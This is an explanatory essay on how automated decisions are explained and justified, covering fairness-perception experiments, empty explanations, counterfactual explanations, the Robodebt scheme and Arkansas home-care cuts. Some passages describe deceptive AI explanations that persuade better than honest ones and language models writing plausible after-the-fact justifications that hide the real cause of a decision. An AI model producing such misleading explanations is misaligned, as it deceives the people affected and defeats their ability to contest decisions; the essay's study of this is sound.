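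The interviews also show why researchers should be wary of asking people how well they understand. Before hearing any answers, only 4 of the 24 participants said that they did not understand the system well. One retired participant based a high rating on television programmes about AI. After the questions and answers, four people rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," said one job-seeker. This realization may well have been progress, since earlier research cited by Schmude and colleagues found that people can learn more about a system while feeling that they understand it less. An organisation that judged its letters by how well customers said they understood might therefore drop the most informative ones.

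Some people wanted to know what their families or the agency's staff thought of the system instead of trying to understand it themselves. One asked how the interviewer would have voted. Others expected their opinion to make no difference and saw little point in learning more. An adviser they trust might help people who think nobody will listen to them, but better wording will not.

### Reasons and perceived fairness

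People generally regard automated public decisions as less fair than human ones. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn that tested whether giving reasons narrows the gap. In it, 4,250 people in Germany read about fictional decisions on a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and university admission. Each participant read that either an official or a computer had decided, and saw one of five versions of the notice.

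In the daycare case, a mother learns that the city cannot offer her a place. One version gives no reason. Another says that the city followed the "applicable regulations", and a third states the general rule that places depend on capacity. The last two state the general rule and add a sentence about her own case, either that the daycare centres she named are full or that the city could have made her an offer if she had considered centres further away. The table shows how much each version raised ratings of fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason, across the three kinds of decision.

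| Reason given | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule, and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings most, and raised them more for computers than for officials. When people got no reason, an empty reason or only a general rule, they rated officials more than 0.47 points fairer than computers. The difference shrank to 0.17 when the explanation gave the cause in the individual case, and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the outcome. The difference practically disappeared in the university case, but people still rated officials somewhat fairer in the daycare case.

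So a public agency has a good reason to refer to the individual case in its letters. But the experiment did not test whether anyone understood the decision. Participants judged decisions about strangers and could not check whether the centres were full. They would presumably have given the same ratings if the reason had been false.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with two other safeguards, human review and a way to contest the decision. Its 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The bank either gave no explanation or gave the weight of each factor and changes that would have led to approval. In some versions, an employee checked cases in which the system's confidence was low. Depending on the version, Kim could not contest the decision, could submit objections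 and new information, or could ask a different person to decide again. Whether the loan was for a house or a holiday made no detectable difference to the effects of these safeguards.

Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim received, and the chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight improved neither rating, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect on the procedure's rating as if it had one. This is a problem for organisations that answer complaints by pointing to human oversight. Participants' overall fairness ratings depended more on the procedure than on the information (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). A bank that wants customers to see it as fair may therefore gain more from offering a working appeal process than from improving its explanation letters.

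Even the appeals did not satisfy people. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one. Their comments also show how hard it is to decide how long an explanation should be. Of the 133 people who saw no explanation, 115 asked for a detailed one, while 23 of the 134 who saw one warned that more information could make it harder to understand. A preliminary study with 58 people used explanation styles that Binns and colleagues had tested earlier. The most popular explanation, which was also the longest, combined weights with changes that would have led to approval.

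### Explanations without content

"We followed the applicable regulations" is what psychologists call a placebic explanation, a statement that has the form of a reason but contains no useful information. The term comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people at a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger with a few pages go first if the stranger added "because I have to make copies".

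In the Max Planck experiment, the empty reason raised fairness ratings nearly half as much as a real one when an official made the decision, and a quarter as much when a computer did. When an official decided university admissions, the empty reason raised ratings as much as the individual reasons did. The rule that applicants read in that case was unusually long, which may have put them off.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust only if people thought they came from a human. In another, by Lee and colleagues, empty explanations made human moderators of online content seem less biased, but not AI moderators. The Max Planck data don't fit this pattern well, because the empty reason worked for computers too, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.30 could be due to chance. *Beyond Satisfaction* also cites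 a study in which empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did.

Recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found users were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on. Lukassen and colleagues also tested explanations that language models had written from SHAP values, for a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, readers estimated how far off each prediction was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when the written explanation was added, which is no detectable change.

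Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for lay readers. The written explanations did not improve their accuracy in any of the five tasks. The explanations raised confidence, but a control with placebo text showed that this was due to the presence of text, not its content. When unusual data made the predictions of the model being explained unreliable, the explanations seemed to make readers worse at noticing. These results are a good reason to run the same tests on humans, but they cannot replace those tests.

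### Trust in faulty systems

An explanation that makes people trust a faulty system is more dangerous than an empty explanation of a correct decision. For *How do I fool you?* (2019), researchers asked 41 people with expert knowledge whether they would trust a model designed to help judges with bail decisions. The experts saw different explanations of the same model. They found the actual model untrustworthy, but misleading explanations led them to trust it. Their trust depended mostly on whether the explanation included race and gender, which a dishonest supplier can easily leave out. *When AI Persuades* (2026) similarly found that trust stayed almost as high when persuasive explanations supported wrong answers.

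Honest explanations can also lead people to trust an AI when it is wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), explanations of single predictions did not help people follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. The paper also reinterprets an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations seemed to improve decisions. The explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and decisions improved only because the AI was much more accurate than the people.

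However, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never increased people's self-reported trust. Explanations reduced it for a classifier with 97% accuracy, and people did not trust a classifier with 3% accuracy whatever explanation came with it. But participants in that experiment labelled the items themselves, so they could probably see that the bad classifier's labels were wrong.

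This difference in what people can check may explain much of the disagreement. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the researchers wanted questions that participants could not answer themselves, since people who can check an answer don't need the explanation. They also avoided a near-perfect AI, because people who trust everything it produces would usually be right. Someone refused a loan is in much the same position as these participants. She knows her own income but can't see how the lender's model treats other people, so she will find it hard to doubt an explanation that sounds reasonable.

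### A clear falsehood and an unusable truth

Suppose the applicant with a score of 10, who is also self-employed, receives two notices. The first, "We do not lend to the self-employed", is clear but false. The second is the lender's program code, which is accurate but unreadable to her.

If the lender asks her which notice she understood, she will choose the false one. She can repeat it, explain it to a friend and answer questions about what it means, but she does not understand the decision. She will predict that an employee with the same income and two missed payments would get a loan, although that person also scores 10. She will also predict that a self-employed person with 50,000 euros and no missed payments would be refused, although that person scores 50. Her predictions may be worse than if she had received no notice, since common sense would have told her that income and missed payments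 matter.

A test of understanding therefore has to compare her answers with what the system does, not with the notice. Plain language, which European law also requires, cannot guarantee a good result. Correct predictions would not prove that the notice is faithful either, just as they did not for the stand-in model that used race.

The program code also fails the test, but it does less harm than the false notice because the applicant knows she doesn't understand it and can take it to someone who does. The false notice gives her no reason to ask anyone, so she may give up her business for a salaried job at the same pay and be refused again. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports how persuasive such falsehoods can be.

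The lender that sends the code is still at fault. Most people have no programmer to consult, and a lender that knows this is withholding an explanation while appearing to give one. It could easily put the whole calculation for such a simple formula into a sentence or two of plain language. If the model has several hundred decision trees, no letter can be both complete and short, but the lender can still state a few facts that it has checked against the model, say that they are not the full explanation, and name someone who will answer questions. Before sending the letter to thousands of people, it could ask a few dozen of them to predict the model's decisions in some cases.

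## The difference between a cause and a justification

An applicant who understands why a lender refused her may still ask what entitled it to do so. The third test, justification, addresses that question. The cause of an output is whatever made the system produce it, while a justification shows that the decision was permissible or right. "Each of your two missed payments took 10 points off your score" states a cause. To justify the refusal, the lender would also have to show that it may lawfully count missed payments, that they predict default well enough to justify deducting 10 points for each, and that she missed two.

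### Four combinations

Suppose an Australian benefits agency has a payslip showing that a man earned A$1,000 in a fortnight for which he reported no earnings. The agency uses the legal rule for how earnings reduce his benefit, sends him the calculation and asks him to repay the excess. Its decision is both explained and justified. If the agency sent him an equally clear calculation that no law allowed it to use, the decision would be explained but not justified.

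A decision can also be justified but unexplained. Suppose the agency uses a complex model to choose whom to ask for payslips, and tests show that the people it picks are far more likely than others to have been overpaid. The agency can defend sending the letters, although nobody can say why the model picked a particular person. *Loomis* is a more disputed example. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reads it as accepting an unexplained score because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence.

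In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families got neither an explanation nor a justification. Opaque risk tools contributed to discrimination against them, and officials followed the results because, in the phrase Górski quotes, the "computer said so".

The payslip letters are justified by facts about the model, and some philosophers think justification always depends on such facts. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) use "justification" for the question of whether an organisation may use a model at all. They divide this question into an epistemic part (is the model reliable?) and a moral part (is its use fair and legitimate?). Reliability depends on the model's track record, which experts can check without seeing inside the model, and the burden of proof is on the developers and the decision-maker. They note that another philosopher,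 Dishaw, thinks instead that a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision.

The right view seems to depend on what the agency does with the output. A good track record may be enough to justify asking someone for a payslip, but the agency needs evidence that she in particular owes money before it takes any from her.

### The arithmetic of Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government took money from people without that evidence. It used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system took a person's yearly employment income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits:

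apparent undeclared income = Y / 26 − r

where Y is the yearly income and r is the amount reported for that fortnight. If the result was above zero, the agency invited the person to prove that she had not under-reported. If she failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

Consider a woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported that she was earning nothing.

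| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to the agency | None required | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the system | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | – | A$1,000 |

The system therefore calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income that never existed. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one). Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$400, so over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$5,200 when she owes nothing.

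A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming benefits in the second half would really owe A$5,200. His tax record shows A$26,000, the same as hers, so a calculation that starts from the yearly figure alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

The problem affects anyone whose earnings vary, not only people who lose a job halfway through the year. Anyone with varying earnings will earn less than her own average in some fortnights. If she claims benefits in one of them, the system will treat her truthful report as false.

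### Why the debts were unlawful

"We divided your yearly income by 26" accurately explains what the system did, and most people could follow it. But the Royal Commission that investigated the Robodebt scheme found that it broke the rules for calculating income in Australia's Social Security Act and often produced wrong results. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

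In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt invalid if the person's benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that she had earned more than she reported. The declaration covers cases where the government had no evidence that she was likely to have earned at a constant rate, and nothing else to support the assumption. Averaging may still be lawful where such evidence exists. For a clerk on a steady wage of A$1,000 a fortnight, dividing her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 gives the right answer. The cause of the output can therefore be the same in a lawful case and an unlawful one. The difference is what the agency knows about how the person earned the money, which is not part of the calculation.

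Averaging also worked against the purpose of the law. Parliament had amended it more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, according to an expert report for the Royal Commission, summarised by its author on Austaxpolicy. People who took such work had uneven earnings, so the system was especially likely to get their cases wrong.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with the debts. On 23 June 2026 the court approved A$475 million in compensation. This adds to about A$112 million paid in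 2022 and the debts the government refunded or cancelled, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### A simple rule that nobody told them

Robodebt was explained only in the sense that anyone who knew the rule could follow it, and most recipients had no chance to do so. The class action said the letters pointed to a difference between the tax office's income figures and the agency's, and asked people to check, confirm or update their income, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the letters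 did not explain why or how the agency had raised a debt, and that some lacked a contact number.

The woman in the example might well have confirmed the tax office's figure of A$26,000, because it was correct. Nothing in such a letter would have warned her that the agency was about to spread the money over months when she had no work. The system also shifted the burden of proof from the agency to recipients, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. Because the scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 tax year, some recipients would have needed payslips more than five years old.

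From a single sentence about dividing by 26, she could have seen what was wrong with the claim, but to know that it was unlawful she also needed the legal basis for the debt. Even specialists could get this wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments using automated decisions explain the process on their websites in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who may notice legal faults that a recipient would miss.

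### Górski's case for justifiable AI

Górski thinks the law should demand justifications from lenders too. When a lender sends customers the output of an explanation method such as SHAP, Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" because the lender formally complies with transparency rules but the customer gains nothing she can use. Such methods were made for developers looking for faults in a model. Researchers showed lawyers documents in which an AI system had marked the passages that most influenced its classification. The lawyers, who were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of the marked passages.

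The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but she defends it with measurements, and other chemists judge the measurements. Legal realists, who study how judges decide in practice, found a similar difference in the courts. Intuition or personal bias may lead a judge to a result, which the judge then supports with legal sources in the written judgment.

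Górski thinks technical explanations often give people the equivalent of a record of which neurons fired in a judge's brain, which nobody expects a judge to publish. A lender is more like a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they cannot simply write that an expert decided the case. By the same reasoning, a bank that buys a score from a credit bureau should have to say why the score supports a refusal.

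On this view, a proper justification states the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and argues from them to the decision. The applicant and the regulator should both be able to examine it. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain automated credit assessments, and Górski interprets this as a duty to give such a justification.

Górski is probably right that most borrowers cannot use a chart of SHAP values, but goes too far in also dismissing formulas and numerical weights as useless to consumers. With the simple lender's formula, an applicant can check the arithmetic and find a wrong entry. The most useful thing the agency could have sent Robodebt recipients was its formula. A letter in Górski's style could have cited the government's power to recover overpayments and the recipient's income of A$26,000, and it might have looked quite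 convincing if it left out the division by 26.

### Reasons written afterwards

The example points to a serious objection to relying on justifications. Someone who defends a decision after making it can choose whichever reasons sound best, and these may hide the real cause. Górski accepts that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications, and suggests supporting them with logical rules based on expert knowledge of the system. Such rules could prevent false statements about the law or the file, but a model could still give accurate reasons that played no part in the decision, as with the résumé that a language model accepted under one name and rejected under another.

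Sometimes the real cause makes little difference. If the law forbids lending to children, refusing a 15-year-old is right whatever the cause. But the rules for loans and jobs usually allow either answer for many applicants. The facts on that résumé could support an interview or a rejection, so citing them cannot show that the name did not decide the outcome. The law also forbids some causes, such as race. In these cases a decision-maker cannot fully justify the decision without knowing what caused it.

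The officials who defended Robodebt gave a misleading account of its history. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department in charge of social security policy had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. New advice in 2017 supported the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. Officials gave the Ombudsman both documents and claimed that the earlier advice concerned a different proposal. They withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this claim was false.

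The Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

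The missing history also affected the courts. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen. The victims reopened the case, and the government agreed to pay the further A$475 million without admitting liability.

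### Asking for both

One answer to the objection is to require both the cause and the justification, so that people can compare them. The agency would have had to write to the woman with the A$26,000 income something like, "Your average income was A$1,000 a fortnight, and you reported none. The law lets us recover benefits for any fortnight in which you earned too much." The mismatch is easy to see, because the first sentence gives an average and the law depends on what she earned in each fortnight.

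The comparison would also expose a lender that takes 10 points off for a postcode but defends its refusals by citing income. Once the lender has to admit that the postcode counted, it has to defend using it.

Requiring both a cause and a justification works less well when nobody can establish the cause. A language model that screens résumés may write both to fit a decision it has already made, leaving the applicant with two plausible explanations that agree with each other. So the requirement answers the objection only where someone can check the cause independently of the people defending the decision.

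That person also needs the power to act on what they find. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts, but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important first-instance decisions on social security, which would at least let other recipients and their lawyers find them.

A decision-maker can also write the justification before it decides any cases. If a lender states in advance which facts it will count and why, it will find it harder to invent a reason for a particular applicant. This protects people only if the decision-maker is honest in the advance justification. The 2015 Robodebt proposal to Australian ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem with it. The Royal Commission recommended that such proposals include any legal advice on whether they require a change in the law.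 Under that rule, ministers would have received the 2014 advice before the first letter went out.

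## What a person can do with an explanation: recourse and contestation

An applicant may know what caused her refusal and how the lender justifies it, but still not know what to do next. An explanation passes the fourth test, usability, if it helps her get a better decision next time or demand a review of this one. Researchers often recommend the counterfactual explanation for both purposes, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

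The applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments scores 10 and needs 20. The lender can truthfully tell her, "With an income of 40,000 euros, you would have got the loan", or "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have got the loan". She does not need to understand the model to use either statement.

### Searching for the smallest change

With a complex model, nobody can work out such sentences by hand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that a program should search for a record that is as close as possible to the applicant's but gets the score she needs. In symbols, it looks for

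arg min over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the applicant's real record, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the score she needs, and d the distance between the two records. The first term is large if the altered record misses the target score, and the second is large if that record differs a lot from the real one. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a miss matters. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the altered record scores close enough to the target.

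The distance needs a common scale, because it is not obvious whether 1,000 euros of income is a bigger change than one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where the sum runs over the inputs k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much people usually differ on it. Suppose five past borrowers earned 20, 30, 40, 50 and 90 thousand euros. The median is 40, their distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of those distances is 10. A change of 10,000 euros therefore counts as a distance of 1. If the same borrowers had missed 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 payments, the MAD would be 1, so one missed payment fewer would also count as 1.

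The two counterfactuals are then equally close to the applicant's record. If the lender used a comparison group with more varied incomes and an income MAD of 20,000 euros, the raise would count as only 0.5 and become the smallest change. So the choice of comparison group affects the answer, as it does for feature attributions. If most borrowers in the group had never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments would be zero, and the lender would need a different scale.

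Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. The table shows the answers for one black student.

| | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
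| Squared distance, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared distance, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute distance, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

A grade average of 5.3 is impossible on the usual American scale, which ends at 4. The program produced it because the unscaled measure counts a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point. The program also set the student's race to −0.3, where 0 means white and 1 means black, until the researchers restricted the value to 0 or 1. The last measure gives the simplest advice because it tends to change few inputs.

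All three counterfactuals change the student's race, which is evidence that the network's prediction for this student depended on it. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race would not show that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the factors the decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. A program can find them by starting its search from different random records.

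### Advice for the next application

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct and focuses on the next application. An explanation helps her only if it names features that she can change. An applicant can do nothing with "If you were three years younger, you would have got an interview", even if it is true. She also cannot undo a missed payment, though she can wait for it to drop off her credit file.

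Advice about features the applicant can change may still fail, because the counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, and changing one feature often changes another. Suppose the lender adds 5 points for anyone who has been in the same job for two years. The applicant qualifies, so her score is 30 − 20 + 5 = 15, and the lender tells her that she needs 5,000 euros more income. She finds a new job that pays 35,000 euros, loses the 5 points, and scores 35 − 20 = 15 again.

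Ignoring causes can also make advice too demanding. A counterfactual might include both a higher income and larger savings, although the higher income would lead to the savings anyway. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, therefore recommend looking for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest record, using a causal model to predict the action's knock-on effects. Wachter and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult for organisations to build accurate causal models and explain them to lay people. A lender could at least warn applicants that they would lose 5 points by changing jobs.

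The lender may also replace its model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that it could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated conditions within a certain time. A lender that refuses to promise this should probably not present the counterfactual as advice.

### Somebody else's missed payment

Suppose that one of the two missed payments belongs to another person with the same name. The applicant's correct score is 30 − 10 = 20, so she qualifies for the loan. Both counterfactuals are still true of the lender's model, but they assume the false entry is correct and imply that she should improve on it. After reading that she needs 40,000 euros, she may take a second job to make up for a stranger's missed payment. The sentence about missed payments is more useful because she may remember missing only one, but it still sounds like advice to pay on time.

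She needs to contest the past decision rather than prepare for the next one. For Huang and Grote, contestability requires information that shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but perhaps not to overturn the decision.

Recourse and contestation usually require different information. For recourse, a loan applicant needs to know about features she can change. To contest a decision, she may need to know whether the lender used her race, gender or age, which it had no right to use and which she cannot easily change. The lender also has less reason to tell her this, because doing so may expose it to a legal claim.

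Treating features as independent does little harm when a person is looking for wrong entries in her data because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a clerk who mistypes one entry does not change the others. They also argue that a counterfactual can save her from checking every item when an organisation holds tens of thousands about her.

Huang and Grote reply that errors like these tend to be random, so the counterfactual a person gets may not mention the wrong entry. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio, and she will notice the error only if the bank mentions that ratio. It would be easier for the bank to send her its record and ask her to confirm it. This is clearly better when the lender uses only two inputs. A lender that uses thousands could send them all and mark those that most influenced the decision.

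### Kyle Behm and selective explanations

Besides wrong data, Huang and Grote consider failures such as discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs for which an algorithm screened applicants partly on personality tests. A lawsuit claimed that the tests were irrelevant to the work and excluded people with certain mental health conditions.

Behm needed the counterfactual "If you had scored better on the personality test, you would have got an interview", but that would not have been enough on its own. He also had to show that his illness caused the low score and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might not.

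Suppose a rejected applicant would have got an interview had he been white. The employer could instead tell him that he would have got one with more work experience, which might be equally true and would give him nothing to complain about. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this selective choice "explanation hacking" and recommend that the decision-maker give the explanation that best helps the person understand why it made the decision. Huang and Grote think this is too weak. The applicant has grounds to contest the decision even if race was not the main reason for it and one more year of experience would have been a smaller change.

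Giving people every relevant counterfactual is impractical. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of features as well as each feature alone. With three features that each have one alternative value, there are 7 possible changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

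The third kind of failure occurs when a generally sound pattern does not apply to a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If the model is 95% accurate, he has a good argument that he is among the 5% it gets wrong. He can make that argument only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and "If you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk" doesn't explain the connection.

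### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people test their own counterfactuals on the model. The loan applicant could enter one missed payment instead of two and see the score rise to 20. Behm could ask about the personality test and race, and the employer could not divert him by answering about work experience instead.

The number of questions has to be limited, because people can use the answers to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. If the simple lender returned exact scores, three well-chosen questions would reveal its whole formula, and a weighted sum of 40 inputs would take 41. A model with hundreds of trees would take far more, so a lender could allow more questions about it before risking its secrets. A lender could also reveal less by returning only "approved" or "refused".

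People may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to patients with headaches who know everything about their habits but not which ones matter. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could help people choose their questions. A published summary of the features that usually matter most would also help and cost much less.

### An error somewhere nearby

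Suppose she finds something odd in the model's answers. Freiesleben and colleagues ask when this should be enough to overturn a decision. They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims, which for the lender means lending to people who will repay. The table shows their four levels of contestability, strongest first.

| Level | What is wrong | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would in fact have repaid | Facts the lender did not consider |
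| Epistemic | Her true features put her chance of repaying above the threshold | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender decides wrongly about someone with a similar record | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with a similar record | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

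(Anchors is a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision for similar people.)

In one example of the problem, a model trained on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not help anyone get a loan, so something is wrong. If the two cases deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the rejection.

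A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows how the rejection can be right. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and its model doubles the true chance for people at the lower end. The model estimates 40% for an applicant whose true chance is 20%, and the lender correctly refuses the loan. It estimates 52% for another applicant whose true chance is 26%, and the lender approves a loan it should have refused. The first applicant can prove that the lender treats similar people differently, but the lender could correct this by refusing both.

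The German example is extreme. The researchers looked for the smallest such change among all rejected applicants and deliberately used an overgrown decision tree with 68% accuracy. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. But their general argument does not depend on the model's quality. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so proof of a mistake nearby is weak evidence about any particular decision. It may still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard, since a lender that finds a 38-unit anomaly has good reason to look at the file again.

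### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence. The first is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the program starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would refuse her. Then

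P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(0.40, 0.60) = 0.40

because 60 of the models are wrong if she should get the loan and 40 are wrong if she should not.

The 40 approvals out of 100 show that her result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice, which seems a better reason for a careful review than for automatic approval. They do not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If she should not get the loan, the 40 approving models are mistaken and the lender's model is right. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could still be wrong, since they may share the same faulty data.

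Proving that the data is wrong can be more decisive. The applicant who proves that one missed payment belongs to someone else can ask the lender to run its model on the corrected record, which scores 20. If the lender still refused her, it would have to argue that its model is wrong. To make this challenge, she needs to see the data the lender holds and be able to test the corrected values.

The third kind is evidence that the lender did not consider. Suppose the applicant missed both payments during an illness, and the lender refuses anyone with more than a 20% chance of default. People with records like hers default 30% of the time, but in the earlier example, those who fell behind during an illness default only 12% of the time. If she can document her illness, she has a strong case for approval, even though the lender's 30% figure was correct for the information it had.

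Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should base decisions on all the available evidence, and that considering more of it would not make decisions worse on average for someone with the best possible models. Lenders rarely have a model that can take account of a hospital letter, so a person has to judge how much it matters. Applicants will also tend to send only evidence that favours them. The researchers' example of a student accused of cheating suggests that a lender can allow for this by asking for particular documents. A professor can ask the student for drafts, notes and the file's version history, which an honest student will often have.

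### Home care in Arkansas

Recourse makes no sense for some decisions. In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. This care includes help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes one recipient, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed. "If you were more severely disabled, you would get more hours" might be a true counterfactual for someone like her, but nobody could treat it as advice.

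Nurses had previously relied on their professional judgement. After the switch, almost half of the people in the programme lost some of their care, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). The programme served about 8,800 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Judge* (2018). A group of recipients who sued the state said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

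Ethel Jacobs, another recipient, sued the state over its explanations. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on the notices but rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough that people can find out what they are. As the Eighth Circuit later recounted, the court ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was reducing benefits. Notices had to refer to the method and be as specific as practicable about the recipient's health and the care she was losing. A recipient could learn from such a notice that the state had recorded her as able to walk, for example, but she could not use it to show that the formula gave too few hours to everyone with her condition.

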